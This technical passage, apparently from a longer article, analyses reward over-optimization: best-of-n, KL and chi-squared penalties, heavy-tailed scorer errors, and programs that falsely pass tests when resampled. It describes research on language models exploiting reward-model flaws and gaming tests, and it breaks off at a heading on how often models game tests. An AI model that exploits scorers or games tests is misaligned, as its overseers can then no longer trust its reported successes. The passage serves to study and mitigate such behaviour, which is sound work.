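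The second audit also limits the risk at larger values of n. The best of 200 draws is the better of two best-of-100 winners, so it is at most twice as likely to be bad. A designer who has measured a 1% risk at n = 100 knows, without testing it, that the risk at n = 200 is at most 2%. By n = 10,000 this limit reaches 100% and is useless. The designer can raise n gradually and repeat the audit as they go, but can't safely jump from a small n to a very large one.

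An audit like this covers only the mix of prompts it used, and the right n can vary a lot from one prompt to another. Huang and colleagues say it may be impossible to know where over-optimization begins for an individual prompt. In tests by Yu and colleagues with the same reward model, going from the best n to 512 reduced the number of correct answers by about a tenth on GSM8K and nine-tenths on BigBench-Hard.

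## KL penalties charge for distance from the base distribution

Best-of-n sampling generates and scores n candidates for every answer. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) instead trains the language model itself to favor high-scoring answers, using a reward model and a KL penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without the penalty, ideal training would make the model produce only the single highest-scoring text, even if the scores were perfect.

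### The policy that training aims for

Let Q be the base distribution and P the distribution of the trained model's outputs. With a KL penalty of strength β, training tries to maximize

E_P[U] − β KL(P‖Q),

the average proxy score minus β times the divergence. The best possible P is the *tilted policy*,

P*(x) = Q(x) exp(U(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

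*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof that P* maximizes the objective. Solving the formula for the score gives U(x) = β ln(P*(x)/Q(x)) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective gives β ln Z − β KL(P‖P*). The first term doesn't depend on P, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when P equals P*.

Every β points of additional score therefore multiply an outcome's odds by e, or about 2.7. In the million-plan example, exploits score five points more than excellent plans.

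| β | Ordinary | Excellent | Exploits | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 48% | 0.08% | 71.4 |
| 4 | 0.1% | 99.5% | 0.35% | 94.6 |
| 1 | 0% | 87% | 13% | 82.7 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 4% | 96% | 4.1 |

The tilted policy with β at 4 does almost as well as the best quantilizer, which averages 94.9. If β is 0.5, a five-point lead in score multiplies the exploits' odds against the excellent plans by 22,000.

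Real training only approximates this policy. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* explains that sampling from it exactly would require summing over every possible continuation of a text.

### Scores as evidence

Korbak and colleagues observe that the tilted policy has the form of Bayes' rule. The base distribution is the prior, exp(U/β) is the likelihood, and P* is the posterior. Training updates the base model on the evidence that its outputs should score well. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a weak penalty amounts to taking this evidence as almost certainly true, while a strong penalty leads to a modest update.

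This helps explain why a penalized model stays fluent and varied. But the scorer supplies the likelihood, so its errors carry into the update. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that language models can exploit flaws in reward models, and that the Bayesian view gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

The Bayesian reading is simplest when the score is pass or fail. The tilted policy multiplies the probability of every passing output by the same factor, so it passes more often, but the proportion of genuine to false successes stays the same. If β is small, nearly every output passes, and the chance of a bad one is then the share of bad outputs among the base model's passes. The typicality claim is about this share.

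A KL penalty helps only if the base model's mix of answers is better than the one training would otherwise reach. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training without a penalty reduced the share of cheating answers among those accepted by about 10 percentage points, and accuracy reached 97.8%. Setting β to 0.3 returned the share to the base model's level and cut accuracy to 82.1%. Under other conditions, training without a penalty raised the share by 66 points.

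### Ranks and sizes

Quantilizers and best-of-n sampling use only the order of the scores. If the exploits' score changed from 100 to a billion, both methods would choose exactly as before. The tilted policy also uses the size of each score, so a single output with an enormous score can receive most of the probability.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* describes a method, *Best-of-Poisson*, for which this difference can nearly disappear. The method draws a random number of candidates, one more than a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, and keeps the highest scorer. If the base model's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its KL divergence from the base model is within 0.007 nats of the tilted policy's at the same average score. But Best-of-Poisson uses only ranks and can raise an output's probability by a factor of at most μ + 1, so it can't approximate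 a tilted policy dominated by one huge score. Training on ranks, as in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, keeps one huge score from dominating but discards any real information in the size of the scores.

### What a KL budget allows

Developers often adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target, K. This only weakly limits how common any rare event can become.

Suppose an event, such as producing an exploit, has probability ε under the base distribution and a after training. Sorting outcomes into those where the event happens and those where it doesn't can't increase the KL divergence, so

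K ≥ a ln(a/ε) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − ε)).

The right-hand side is at least a ln(1/ε) − ln 2. Rearranging gives

a ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/ε).

In the million-plan example, ε is 1 in 100,000. Best-of-100 produces an exploit 0.1% of the time, but a KL limit of 3.6 nats, the standard figure for best-of-100, allows exploits up to about 37% of the time. Even a limit of 2.3 nats, the actual KL divergence of best-of-100 in this example, would allow them about a quarter of the time. If exploits were 1,000 times rarer, the risk under best-of-100 would also fall 1,000-fold, but the maximum exploit rate under the 3.6-nat limit would fall only to about 23%.

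The tilted policy reaches this limit only if exploits have extreme scores. In the next table, the exploits' score increases while their true value stays at 0, and β is adjusted to keep the divergence at 3.6 nats.

| Exploits' proxy score | Chance of an exploit | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18% | 88.8 |
| 110 | 0.7% | 88.2 |
| 120 | 2.8% | 85.8 |
| 150 | 21% | 60.5 |
| 200 | 34% | 39.5 |
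| 1,000 | 37% | 32.0 |

Best-of-100 has a 0.1% chance of an exploit and an average true value of 78.4 in every row. The tilted policy does better in the first three rows because it responds to the size of the gap between ordinary and excellent plans, which is large. By the fourth row, this sensitivity to size is a serious weakness.

A KL limit gives better protection against a single bizarre string. Kwa and colleagues searched for strings that a reward model scored highly and found one with a probability of about e^−1340 under a Llama chat model. Producing it even 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, so a limit of 3.6 nats keeps its probability below about 0.3%. But if an exploit comes in many versions, ε is their total probability, which may be far higher than that of any one string.

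### Extreme scores at almost no cost

Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target average proxy score and any KL divergence above zero, some policy beats the target while staying within that divergence of the base distribution.

Their construction uses a constant c and a much higher threshold t. The new policy produces outputs scoring above t with total probability c/t, and makes all other outputs slightly less likely. Since the boosted outputs score more than t, they contribute more than c to the average. If F(t) is the base probability of a score above t, the divergence is at most about

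(c/t) ln( (c/t) / F(t) ).

As t grows, c/t shrinks towards zero. The logarithm grows more slowly than t, because a heavy tail falls more slowly than any exponential. The divergence therefore approaches zero, while the gain in score stays at least c.

Suppose F(t) is 1/t³ for scores above 1, so the average score is 1.5. With c at 100 and t at one million, the share of outputs scoring above a million rises from 10⁻¹⁸ to 1 in 10,000. The average score rises to about 150, with a KL divergence of only 0.003 nats. With t at one billion, the same gain requires a divergence of about 0.000005 nats. If F(t) were e⁻ᵗ instead, which is not heavy-tailed, the divergence would approach c, or 100 nats, as t grew.

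In the first case, 9,999 outputs in 10,000 are just like the base model's. If the extreme scores come from error, the proxy score can rise without limit while the average true value hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. The resulting model could be worse than the base model if each exploit does great harm, because exploits are 100 trillion times more common.

The result also applies to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text, and a model could in principle produce any distribution over texts. If text length is limited, a model has finitely many possible outputs, so its scores can't be strictly heavy-tailed, but they can be approximately heavy-tailed over the range that matters.

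The theorem proves only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues stress that training may not find them. The reward models they measured also appeared light-tailed. They think the proxy score and the divergence would more likely both keep growing, which could allow true value to grow too. Trial and error would also be unlikely to find the policy in the example, since it would first have to produce an output with a base probability of 10⁻¹⁸.

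They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target. More extreme exploits then use up part of the allowed divergence. Once the average score is high, the easiest way to make room for them may be to let ordinary outputs fall back to the base model's quality.

### Limiting the scores

One simple fix is to bound the scores. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most R, no outcome is more than exp(R/β) times as likely under the tilted policy as under the base distribution, and the construction with ever-higher thresholds no longer works.

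In the million-plan example, suppose exploits score 1,000 and the budget is 3.6 nats. Clipping every score at 100 reduces the chance of an exploit from 37% to 0.18%. Clipping at 95 is better, because exploits then tie with excellent plans and remain 0.1% of the high scorers no matter how small β is. But the designer has to know roughly how high a legitimate plan can score.

Clipping also has a drawback if some outcomes really are extreme. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so an agent with clipped rewards would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one. They contrast this with Atari games, where researchers commonly clip each change in score to between −1 and 1.

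The limit must apply to each outcome's score. If training instead caps the benefit from the *average* score, a policy can get nearly all of that benefit from a few extreme exploits while staying close to the base model everywhere else to avoid the penalty.

### Penalizing the ratio instead of its logarithm

Another repair is to change the penalty. KL divergence averages ln(P/Q), so making an outcome a million times likelier counts as only 13.8 in the average. The *chi-squared divergence*, χ², averages the ratio itself:

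χ²(P‖Q) = E_P[P/Q] − 1.

Under χ², the same outcome counts as a million. An event with base probability ε can reach a probability of at most √(ε(1 + χ²)), however high its score. The next table uses the standard best-of-100 figure for each kind of limit.

| What the designer limits | Limit | Maximum chance of an exploit if ε is 1 in 100,000 | If ε is 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 3.6 nats | 37% | 23% |
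| Chi-squared divergence | 49 | 2.2% | 0.07% |
| Probability cap | 100 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

Chi-squared divergence also rules out the policy in the heavy-tailed example, where the KL divergence is 0.003 nats but χ² is about ten billion. It doesn't work for all heavy tails, though. If F(t) were 1/t^1.5, the scores would have infinite variance, and the same construction would drive χ² to zero as well.

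Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a guarantee from the correlation r between proxy score and true value under the base policy, which must be positive. Measuring both in standard deviations under the base policy, they show that the improvement in true value is at least

(1/r) × (improvement in proxy score − √((1 − r²)χ²)).

In the million-plan example, r is 0.9975. For a quantilizer with q = 1%, χ² is 99, and the formula guarantees an average true value of at least 92.0. The actual average is 94.9. When q is 0.001%, only exploits remain, and both the guaranteed and actual averages are about 0.

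The correlation r is hard to estimate. A random sample of 10,000 plans has a 90% chance of containing no exploits, in which case the measured correlation is exactly 1 and the formula gives a penalty of zero. The guarantee therefore depends on knowing about the rare errors it is meant to protect against.

### A chi-squared penalty for language models

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to models that learn from a fixed set of preference comparisons. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains a language model on these comparisons without a separate reward model and has a built-in KL penalty. The paper adds a chi-squared penalty to DPO by changing one line of code.

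Adding the chi-squared term restores a useful cap on how much the policy can raise an output's probability. If true rewards range from 0 to R, the ideal policy under the combined penalty makes no output more than roughly 1 + R/β times as likely as it is under the base distribution. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, that limit is about 21 times, compared with about 485 million times under a KL penalty alone.

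Huang and colleagues show why this matters when data is scarce. Suppose a safe answer has a reward of 0.5 and makes up half of the base model's output. Two rare answers, with rewards of 1 and 0, each have a probability of 1 in 2,000. The comparisons include neither rare answer, so the learner may mistake the bad one for the good one. If it does, a KL penalty with β at 0.03 makes the bad answer thousands of times more likely than the safe one, while the chi-squared version limits the bad answer's probability to about 3%. A larger β would protect the KL version too, but would also keep the trained model closer to the base model when the scores are right.

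Their main theorem generalizes this. With a suitable β, the shortfall against any comparison policy shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. It also depends on how well the base model covers that one policy, but the base model needn't cover every policy the learner might choose.

Huang and colleagues tested DPO and the chi-squared version on summarizing posts, using a language model with 1 billion parameters and GPT-4o as the judge. With β at 0.05 and one pass through the data, a standard setting and the best one tested for both methods, the chi-squared version won 56.5% of comparisons against a baseline and DPO won 55.8%, a difference within the margin of error. With β at 0.005 and four passes, the chi-squared version won 51.6% and DPO won 0.5%. The chi-squared version's advantage is therefore mainly that it loses less performance when β is badly chosen, which is still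 useful to a designer who can't measure true value.

### Counting where a policy ends up

In longer tasks, the penalty's effect also depends on what it compares. The usual KL penalty compares two policies' action probabilities in each situation. Laidlaw and colleagues propose comparing the policies' *occupancy measures*, which record how often each policy reaches a situation and takes a given action there.

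They illustrate the difference with a simulated insulin controller for people with diabetes. The proxy rewards saving money, so the trained controller gives slightly less insulin each time. Each dose looks close to the base policy's, but over many steps the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty on occupancy detects this because the base policy rarely leads to such glucose levels.

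Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in several simulations and on a language model. In the language model test, a large reward model supplied the true reward and a smaller one supplied the proxy. The table gives median true rewards, where higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
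| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| KL penalty on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |

For a chatbot giving a single reply, the two kinds of comparison are equivalent, so both give the same KL figures for the language model. In the glucose task, nearly all the improvement comes from switching to occupancy, and changing from KL to chi-squared adds little. On the language model, the chi-squared penalty's advantage of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation across KL training runs, which was 0.27.

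The results also use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a designer normally couldn't identify. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) raises this objection and also finds that Laidlaw and colleagues undertrained the neural network that estimates occupancy by learning to tell the two policies apart. Their policies therefore still visited situations that the base policy never reached, where the guarantee doesn't apply. Training the network more thoroughly greatly reduced these visits in some environments.

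Liu and colleagues also propose a different objective, which trains the policy to do well under the worst true reward that has the given correlation to the proxy. This tightens the guarantee. For the million-plan quantilizer with q at 1%, the guarantee rises from 92.0 to 94.9, almost exactly the actual average.

Their tests included a language model trained on a 70-million-parameter reward model, with an 8-billion-parameter model supplying the true reward. The new method had the best worst-case results and was competitive on true reward. The worst-case results are less impressive because the method optimizes worst-case reward. The method still outperformed training on several reward models combined, which raised the average true reward only slightly above the base model's.

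### Recent alternatives to the KL penalty

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty gave no more true reward than stopping training early. Some developers of reasoning models now leave the penalty out, as *DAPO* (2025) does. Newer results suggest that a penalty can help, but that distance from the base model may be the wrong thing to penalize.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares several ways to limit reward hacking in Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Gradient regularization penalizes steep gradients, which steers training towards settings where small changes to the model matter less, without requiring the model to stay near its starting point. The KL penalty worked reasonably well, but gradient regularization generally did better, especially with weaker reward models. With the strongest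 reward model, a third method did slightly better than gradient regularization. It keeps the KL penalty but periodically replaces the base model with the current one, so the total distance from the original can keep growing.

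## Whether the scorer's errors are extreme or tied to quality

A penalty or a cap limits how far selection can move from the base distribution. The quality of the selected outcomes still depends on how extreme the scorer's errors get and whether bad outcomes tend to get larger errors than good ones.

### Why a high score usually has one cause

Suppose true value V and error X are independent, with

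P(V > x) = e^(−x), and P(X > x) = x^(−3) for x ≥ 1.

The average true value is 1, and the error is heavy-tailed. Value and error are about equally likely to exceed 5, but error is about 22 times as likely as value to exceed 10 and about 60,000 times as likely to exceed 20. A value of 10 and an error of 10 would also give a score of 20, but an error above 20 is about 2,800 times as likely as a value and an error that both exceed 10. A very high score therefore nearly always comes from an outcome of ordinary value with a huge error.

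If value and error both follow a standard normal distribution, a high total usually comes from both being high. Both exceed 3 about 1,800 times as often as the error alone exceeds 6.

The difference comes from how much quality helps an outcome reach a high score. It helps very little when errors are heavy-tailed. In the heavy-tailed example, an outcome with a true value of 2 needs an error of 18 to score 20, while an outcome with a true value of 0 needs an error of 20. Errors above 18 are only 1.4 times as common as errors above 20. With standard normal error, the same two outcomes need errors of 4 and 6 to score 6, and errors above 4 are 32,000 times as common as errors above 6.

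### What happens as the threshold rises

Kwa and colleagues prove two theorems about E[V | U ≥ t], the average true value of outcomes that score at least t. Both assume that true value has a finite average and is independent of the error.

The theorem for heavy-tailed error requires the error to be *subexponential*. This means that the sum of two independent errors exceeds a very high level about twice as often as a single error does, because one of the two usually accounts for nearly all of the total. True value must also have a lighter tail than the error, so that for some p > 1,

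tᵖ P(V > t) / P(X > t) → 0.

Then E[V | U ≥ t] approaches E[V], the base average, as t rises.

The theorem for light-tailed error requires

P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) → 0,

which is slightly stronger than a tail that falls faster than every exponential. If true value has no upper limit, E[V | U ≥ t] then rises without limit.

The next table uses the true values from the example above to compare the heavy-tailed error with a normal error of the same mean and variance.

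| Threshold (t) | Average true value, heavy-tailed error | Average true value, normal error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| 7 | 3.7 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 8.8 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 18.8 |
| 50 | 1.1 | 48.8 |

With heavy-tailed error, the best threshold is about 7, which selects roughly the top 1%. Raising the threshold further loses most of the gain.

These theorems concern typical high-scoring outcomes, not the highest-scoring one. They describe a random draw from all outcomes above the threshold, like a quantilizer with a shrinking q. When scores have no upper limit, there may be no highest-scoring outcome.

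### Independent errors can't make selection worse than chance

Kwa and colleagues count this return to the base average as catastrophic Goodhart, but that average may be acceptable. If errors are independent of quality, bad outcomes are never more common above a threshold than in the base distribution. Good and bad outcomes then have the same distribution of errors, and a good outcome needs less error to pass, so it is at least as likely to pass.

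In the example, suppose an outcome is bad if its true value is below 3, which makes 95% of the base distribution bad. About 46% of outcomes scoring above 7 are bad. The share is 73% above 10 and 92% above 20, and it approaches 95% as the threshold rises. If only 1% of the base distribution were bad, the share among high-scoring outcomes could never exceed 1%.

Extreme errors can therefore make selection useless. But when most of the base distribution is good, most high scorers can be bad only if the errors depend on quality.

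### Weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examines whether the score still tracks true value among the top scorers. The correlation between score and true value in that group is close to zero in the *weak* form of Goodhart's law and negative in the *strong* form.

Further selection can still be useful when the correlation is near zero. With normal errors, the correlation slowly approaches zero because the scores above a high threshold are bunched closely together, but the average true value keeps rising.

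Heavy-tailed errors can produce the strong form. In the earlier example, an outcome with a true value of 0 needs an error of at least 20 to pass a threshold of 20. Errors above 20 average 30, so its average score when it passes is 30. An outcome with a true value of 10 needs an error of at least 10. Errors above 10 average 15, so its average score when it passes is 25. Among the outcomes that pass, the worse one therefore tends to score higher.

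El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb for such cases. If the correlation between score and true value is ρ in the base distribution, selecting less than a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, that means never selecting less than the top 14%. The rule can be much too cautious. For the million plans, it sets the limit at the top 7%, even though the top 1% has a higher average true value. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, the limit is about 1 in 256, but the strong form appears only at about 1 in 4 million. True value is also heavy-tailed in that example, which helps the best outcomes score as high as those with the largest errors. If true value has a heavier tail than the error, the correlation among top scorers approaches 1.

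### When true value has a maximum

The theorem for light-tailed error assumes that true value has no upper limit, which doesn't hold for mathematics problems, where an answer is either right or wrong. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where true value has an upper limit and errors are independent. The average true value of high scorers then approaches the maximum if the error is normally distributed, but returns to the base average if the error is heavy-tailed.

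If the error's tail falls exponentially, the average true value of high scorers levels off between the overall average and the maximum as the score cutoff rises. For example, if true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.25, the high scorers' average true value rises from 0.5 to about 0.77 and stays there.

These limits may not matter for the number of samples people actually draw. Gui and colleagues simulated best-of-n with errors from several heavy-tailed distributions. By n = 512, true reward had clearly fallen from its peak for the heaviest tails but was still rising for the least heavy, although the theory predicts that it eventually falls there too.

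Heavy-tailed errors can also be mistaken for normal ones. If one error in a million comes from a heavy-tailed distribution and the rest are normal, a sample of a few thousand will probably look entirely normal. Gui and colleagues prove that no finite sample can rule out a decline at values of n larger than the sample size.

### Do reward models make extreme errors?

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (words and word fragments) and 16,000 replies written by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores on random sequences and Starling's scores on the replies looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores on random sequences were harder to interpret because they included one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

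Random samples rarely contain the most extreme cases, so the researchers also ran the search for high-scoring strings mentioned earlier. The best string it found scored 2.24 on Starling, while the chat model's replies averaged about 0.33. A model that produced this string 1% of the time would raise its average score by only about 0.02.

The results suggest light tails, but the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. The study also measured scores rather than errors. Light-tailed scores usually mean light-tailed errors, but extreme errors and extreme values could cancel out in the score.

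*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise says that common open reward models often look roughly light-tailed on familiar kinds of prompts. But *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) warns that such estimates can easily mislead. It notes that earlier studies, including the 2024 one, lacked a pre-registered procedure for checking how well the tail model fits and whether the estimate changes with the tail cutoff.

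Choosing the cutoff is a problem for the *Hill estimator*, a standard tool for estimating how heavy a tail is from the largest values in a sample. *Best-of-Tails* (2026), which applies the estimator separately to each prompt, explains that using only the most extreme values makes the estimate noisy, while including more values brings in data from outside the tail. The paper's scores lie between 0 and 1, so a "heavy" tail there means that many answers score close to 1, not that a few have enormous scores.

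Rescaling the scores can change their tail. Exponentiating normally distributed scores, for example, makes their distribution heavy-tailed without changing their ranking, and quantilizers and best-of-n use only the ranking. For these methods, a light-tailed score is reassuring only if the error is also independent of quality on the measured scale.

Rescaling does affect training with a KL penalty. Zhang and colleagues raised the absolute values of a reward model's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, keeping the signs. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with a KL penalty and used a stronger reward model to judge it. The stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed. They were much more stable under Rényi penalties, which, like the chi-squared penalty, penalize large increases in an outcome's probability more heavily. The experiment doesn't fully isolate the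 effect of the tail, because the eighth power turns a score of 3 into 6,561, which also makes a penalty of the same strength much weaker relative to the reward.

Future scorers' errors may have heavier tails than those of current reward models. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point to feedback loops, in which a system changes the environment that its designers used to test it. They simulated a recommender whose test score underestimated how much users' preferences would drift towards what they had already seen. Across 100,000 random settings, the test score had a correlation of 0.8 with true performance. The best setting had a true performance of about 56,500, but the setting with the highest test score had a true performance of only 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this suggestive, not compelling evidence about real systems.

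### Why true reward can fall with light-tailed errors

True reward eventually fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, which is puzzling if reward models have light-tailed errors. Gui and colleagues prove that when errors are normal and independent of quality, the average true value under best-of-n never falls as n grows, whatever the distribution of true values. A fall therefore means that the errors aren't normal or aren't independent of quality.

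Kwa and colleagues think the errors depend on quality. Answers that a reward model greatly overrates may have features that people dislike. This fits Gao and colleagues' explanation, since answers unlike the training data could be both worse and harder to score. Kwa and colleagues also mention two other possibilities, that a better search would find heavy tails in open reward models, or that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors.

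They give a simple example in which selecting for high scores fails because the error depends on true value. True value follows a standard normal distribution. If it lies between −1 and 1, the score has a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Outside that range, the score equals the true value. The error is light-tailed. It also averages zero at every true value, so checking for bias would not reveal the problem.

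Outcomes with very high true values exist, but high-scoring mediocre ones are far more common. Above a score threshold of 6, outcomes with true values between −1 and 1 outnumber all others by more than a million to one. The average true value of outcomes above the threshold therefore stays bounded as the threshold rises, but it would grow without limit if the error were independent of true value.

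### When bad outcomes have wider errors

In the earlier example with unequal noise, bad options had errors 50 times as wide as good ones, and selection did worse than choosing at random. A much smaller difference is enough to cause this. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct. The scores of correct answers follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, while those of incorrect answers follow one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5.

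| Threshold | Share of high scorers that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 66% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 26% |
| 5 | 7% |
| 6 | 1% |

Moderate selection helps because correct answers score higher on average, but strong selection fails because incorrect answers have more extreme scores. At a threshold of 5, the typicality claim is true even though the scores are normally distributed and half of the base distribution is good.

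Checking the mean and variance of a scorer's errors at every level of true value may not reveal that extreme errors are more likely for worse outcomes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has the same mean and variance at every level, but a heavier tail at lower levels. As the score threshold rises, the average true value of the outcomes above it falls without limit.

Errors that depend on true value are not always dangerous. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study a true value and an error that are jointly normal. If true value varies more than the error, the average true value of high scorers rises without limit as the score cutoff rises, whatever the correlation between value and error. In this model, selection does harm only if score and true value are negatively correlated across the whole base distribution, which an ordinary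 audit would detect.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also combine heavy tails with dependence. In their example, worse outcomes tend to have larger errors, and the average true value of high scorers approaches the minimum possible instead of returning to the base average. They use "strong" only for this result, unlike El-Mhamdi and Hoang, who define it differently. The decline is faster when the error has a lighter tail, so the weight of the tail does not reliably predict the harm once errors depend on quality.

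### Measurements from 2026

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, looked for this kind of dependence in real reward models. They used six recent reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model, covering mathematics, formal proofs and programming. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect answers often had a larger variance. In some settings, best-of-n accuracy rose and then fell as n increased.

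Yano and colleagues take the larger variance as evidence that reward hacking is frequent. This inference is uncertain because terrible answers with very low scores also increase the variance, and best-of-n never selects them.

Even if incorrect answers do have a wider upper tail, it may not matter in practice. Yano and colleagues estimate how many draws it takes for the best incorrect answer to score as high as the best correct one. With the means and standard deviations in the table above, their formula gives about 7 draws. If the standard deviation for incorrect answers were 1.2 instead of 1.5, it would give about 270,000, and if it were 1.1, about 5 × 10²¹.

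They use the same formula to decide, without checking any answers, when to stop sampling. Their method splits the scores into two normal distributions and assumes that the one with the higher mean contains the correct answers. On data where best-of-n eventually declined, this improved accuracy and saved computation. But the assumption fails in the case where a designer most needs protection, when the scorer gives wrong answers higher scores on average.

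Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt, and compared the top-scoring eighth of answers with the average answer. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top eighth were correct at least as often as average. In the other six, all on a programming task, they were correct less often.

With one 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and had dropped by 5.9 percentage points at n = 32. With three others, any selection reduced accuracy, by between 7.6 and 17.1 points. One of the three was a 7-billion-parameter Starling model, like the one that had looked light-tailed on chat replies in 2024, so a light tail on chat replies evidently doesn't guarantee good choices between programs.

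How an answer is presented to the scorer can matter too. In another test, Gui and colleagues had reward models score 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. When the models were given both question and answer, none showed a statistically clear decline in accuracy as n increased. When one of them was given only the answer, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and fell by 6 points by n = 256. Hiding the question but keeping the usual chat format caused no clear decline, so the format was probably part of the problem.

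Gui and colleagues also tested which measurements could predict where limiting n would help on new data. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the correctness of top-scoring answers reached 0.98 and ordinary ranking accuracy reached 0.97. The spread of the highest scores, which is calculated without using correctness, reached only 0.36.

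## How many high scores are false

The share of high scorers that are correct is easiest to calculate when a grader gives only two scores, pass and fail, as many software tests do. Suppose the base distribution produces a genuine success with probability g and a false success with probability f, and both pass. The false share of passes is then

f / (f + g).

In the next table, f is always 0.1%, and the task gets harder from row to row.

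| Genuine successes (g) | Pass rate | False share of passes |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30.1% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 0.11% | 91% |

False successes are no more common in the last row than in the first. The typicality claim becomes true there only because genuine successes are rare. The random-plan argument can apply to superhuman tasks for the same reason.

A designer can see the pass rate but can't separate it into f and g without checking answers. The false share of passes is f divided by the pass rate. Suppose an audit shows that f is at most 0.1%. If 30% of attempts pass, at most about 0.3% of the passes are false. If only 0.2% pass, up to half of the passes could be false. A pass on a task that the system nearly always fails is therefore weak evidence of success. The audit has to cover tasks of similar difficulty because f may change with difficulty.

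### Maximizing and sampling give the same result

A pass/fail grader gives every pass the highest possible score, so a maximizer has no reason to prefer one pass to another. If it picks passes in proportion to their base probabilities, its chance of a false success is f/(f + g), the same as when a quantilizer or best-of-n sampling picks a pass. A maximizer that takes the first pass it finds could do better or worse, depending on where it looks first.

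Taylor's guarantee still holds here, but it isn't very reassuring. In the last row of the table, a quantilizer with q at 0.11% draws only from passes. The guarantee caps its chance of a false success at 91%, which is also the actual chance. If q is ten times larger, that chance falls to 9%, but only because 90% of the draws are now failures, and the remaining 1% are genuine successes.

### Resampling until a program passes

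Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this problem with short programming exercises. They had language models write at least 200 programs for each exercise on one benchmark and 50 on another. They counted a pass as false if the program passed the benchmark's original tests but failed a much larger set.

More attempts make a pass more likely, but they don't change the share of passes that are false for a given exercise. This limits accuracy even with unlimited computing power. Weaker models had a higher share of false passes, and some couldn't match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy with any number of attempts.

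Across a set of exercises, the false share also grew with the number of attempts. Easy exercises produce a pass within a few tries, so later passes come mostly from hard ones. If half the tasks are like the first row of the table above and half are like the last, the share of passes that are false rises from 0.7% with one attempt per task to 37% with up to 1,000 attempts, stopping at the first pass.

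Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct program one point and subtracted a penalty for each false pass. With a penalty of four points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared. When the penalty was high enough, it was best not to try. With a penalty of c points, submitting a program that passes is worthwhile only if the share of passes that are false is below 1/(1 + c), or 20% when c is 4. For some models this share rose only gradually, so many more attempts were worthwhile when the penalty was low.

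A false success can happen without cheating. The researchers read ten of the false passes and repeatedly found faulty logic, overlooked cases such as an empty list, and slow code.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) builds on this work. Its method measures a checker's errors and uses them to choose how many samples to draw and how much to rely on the checker. It allows for repeated checks making the same mistake. A second check that independently catches 90% of false successes reduces f tenfold, but one that repeats the first check's mistakes doesn't reduce it at all.

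### How often current models game tests

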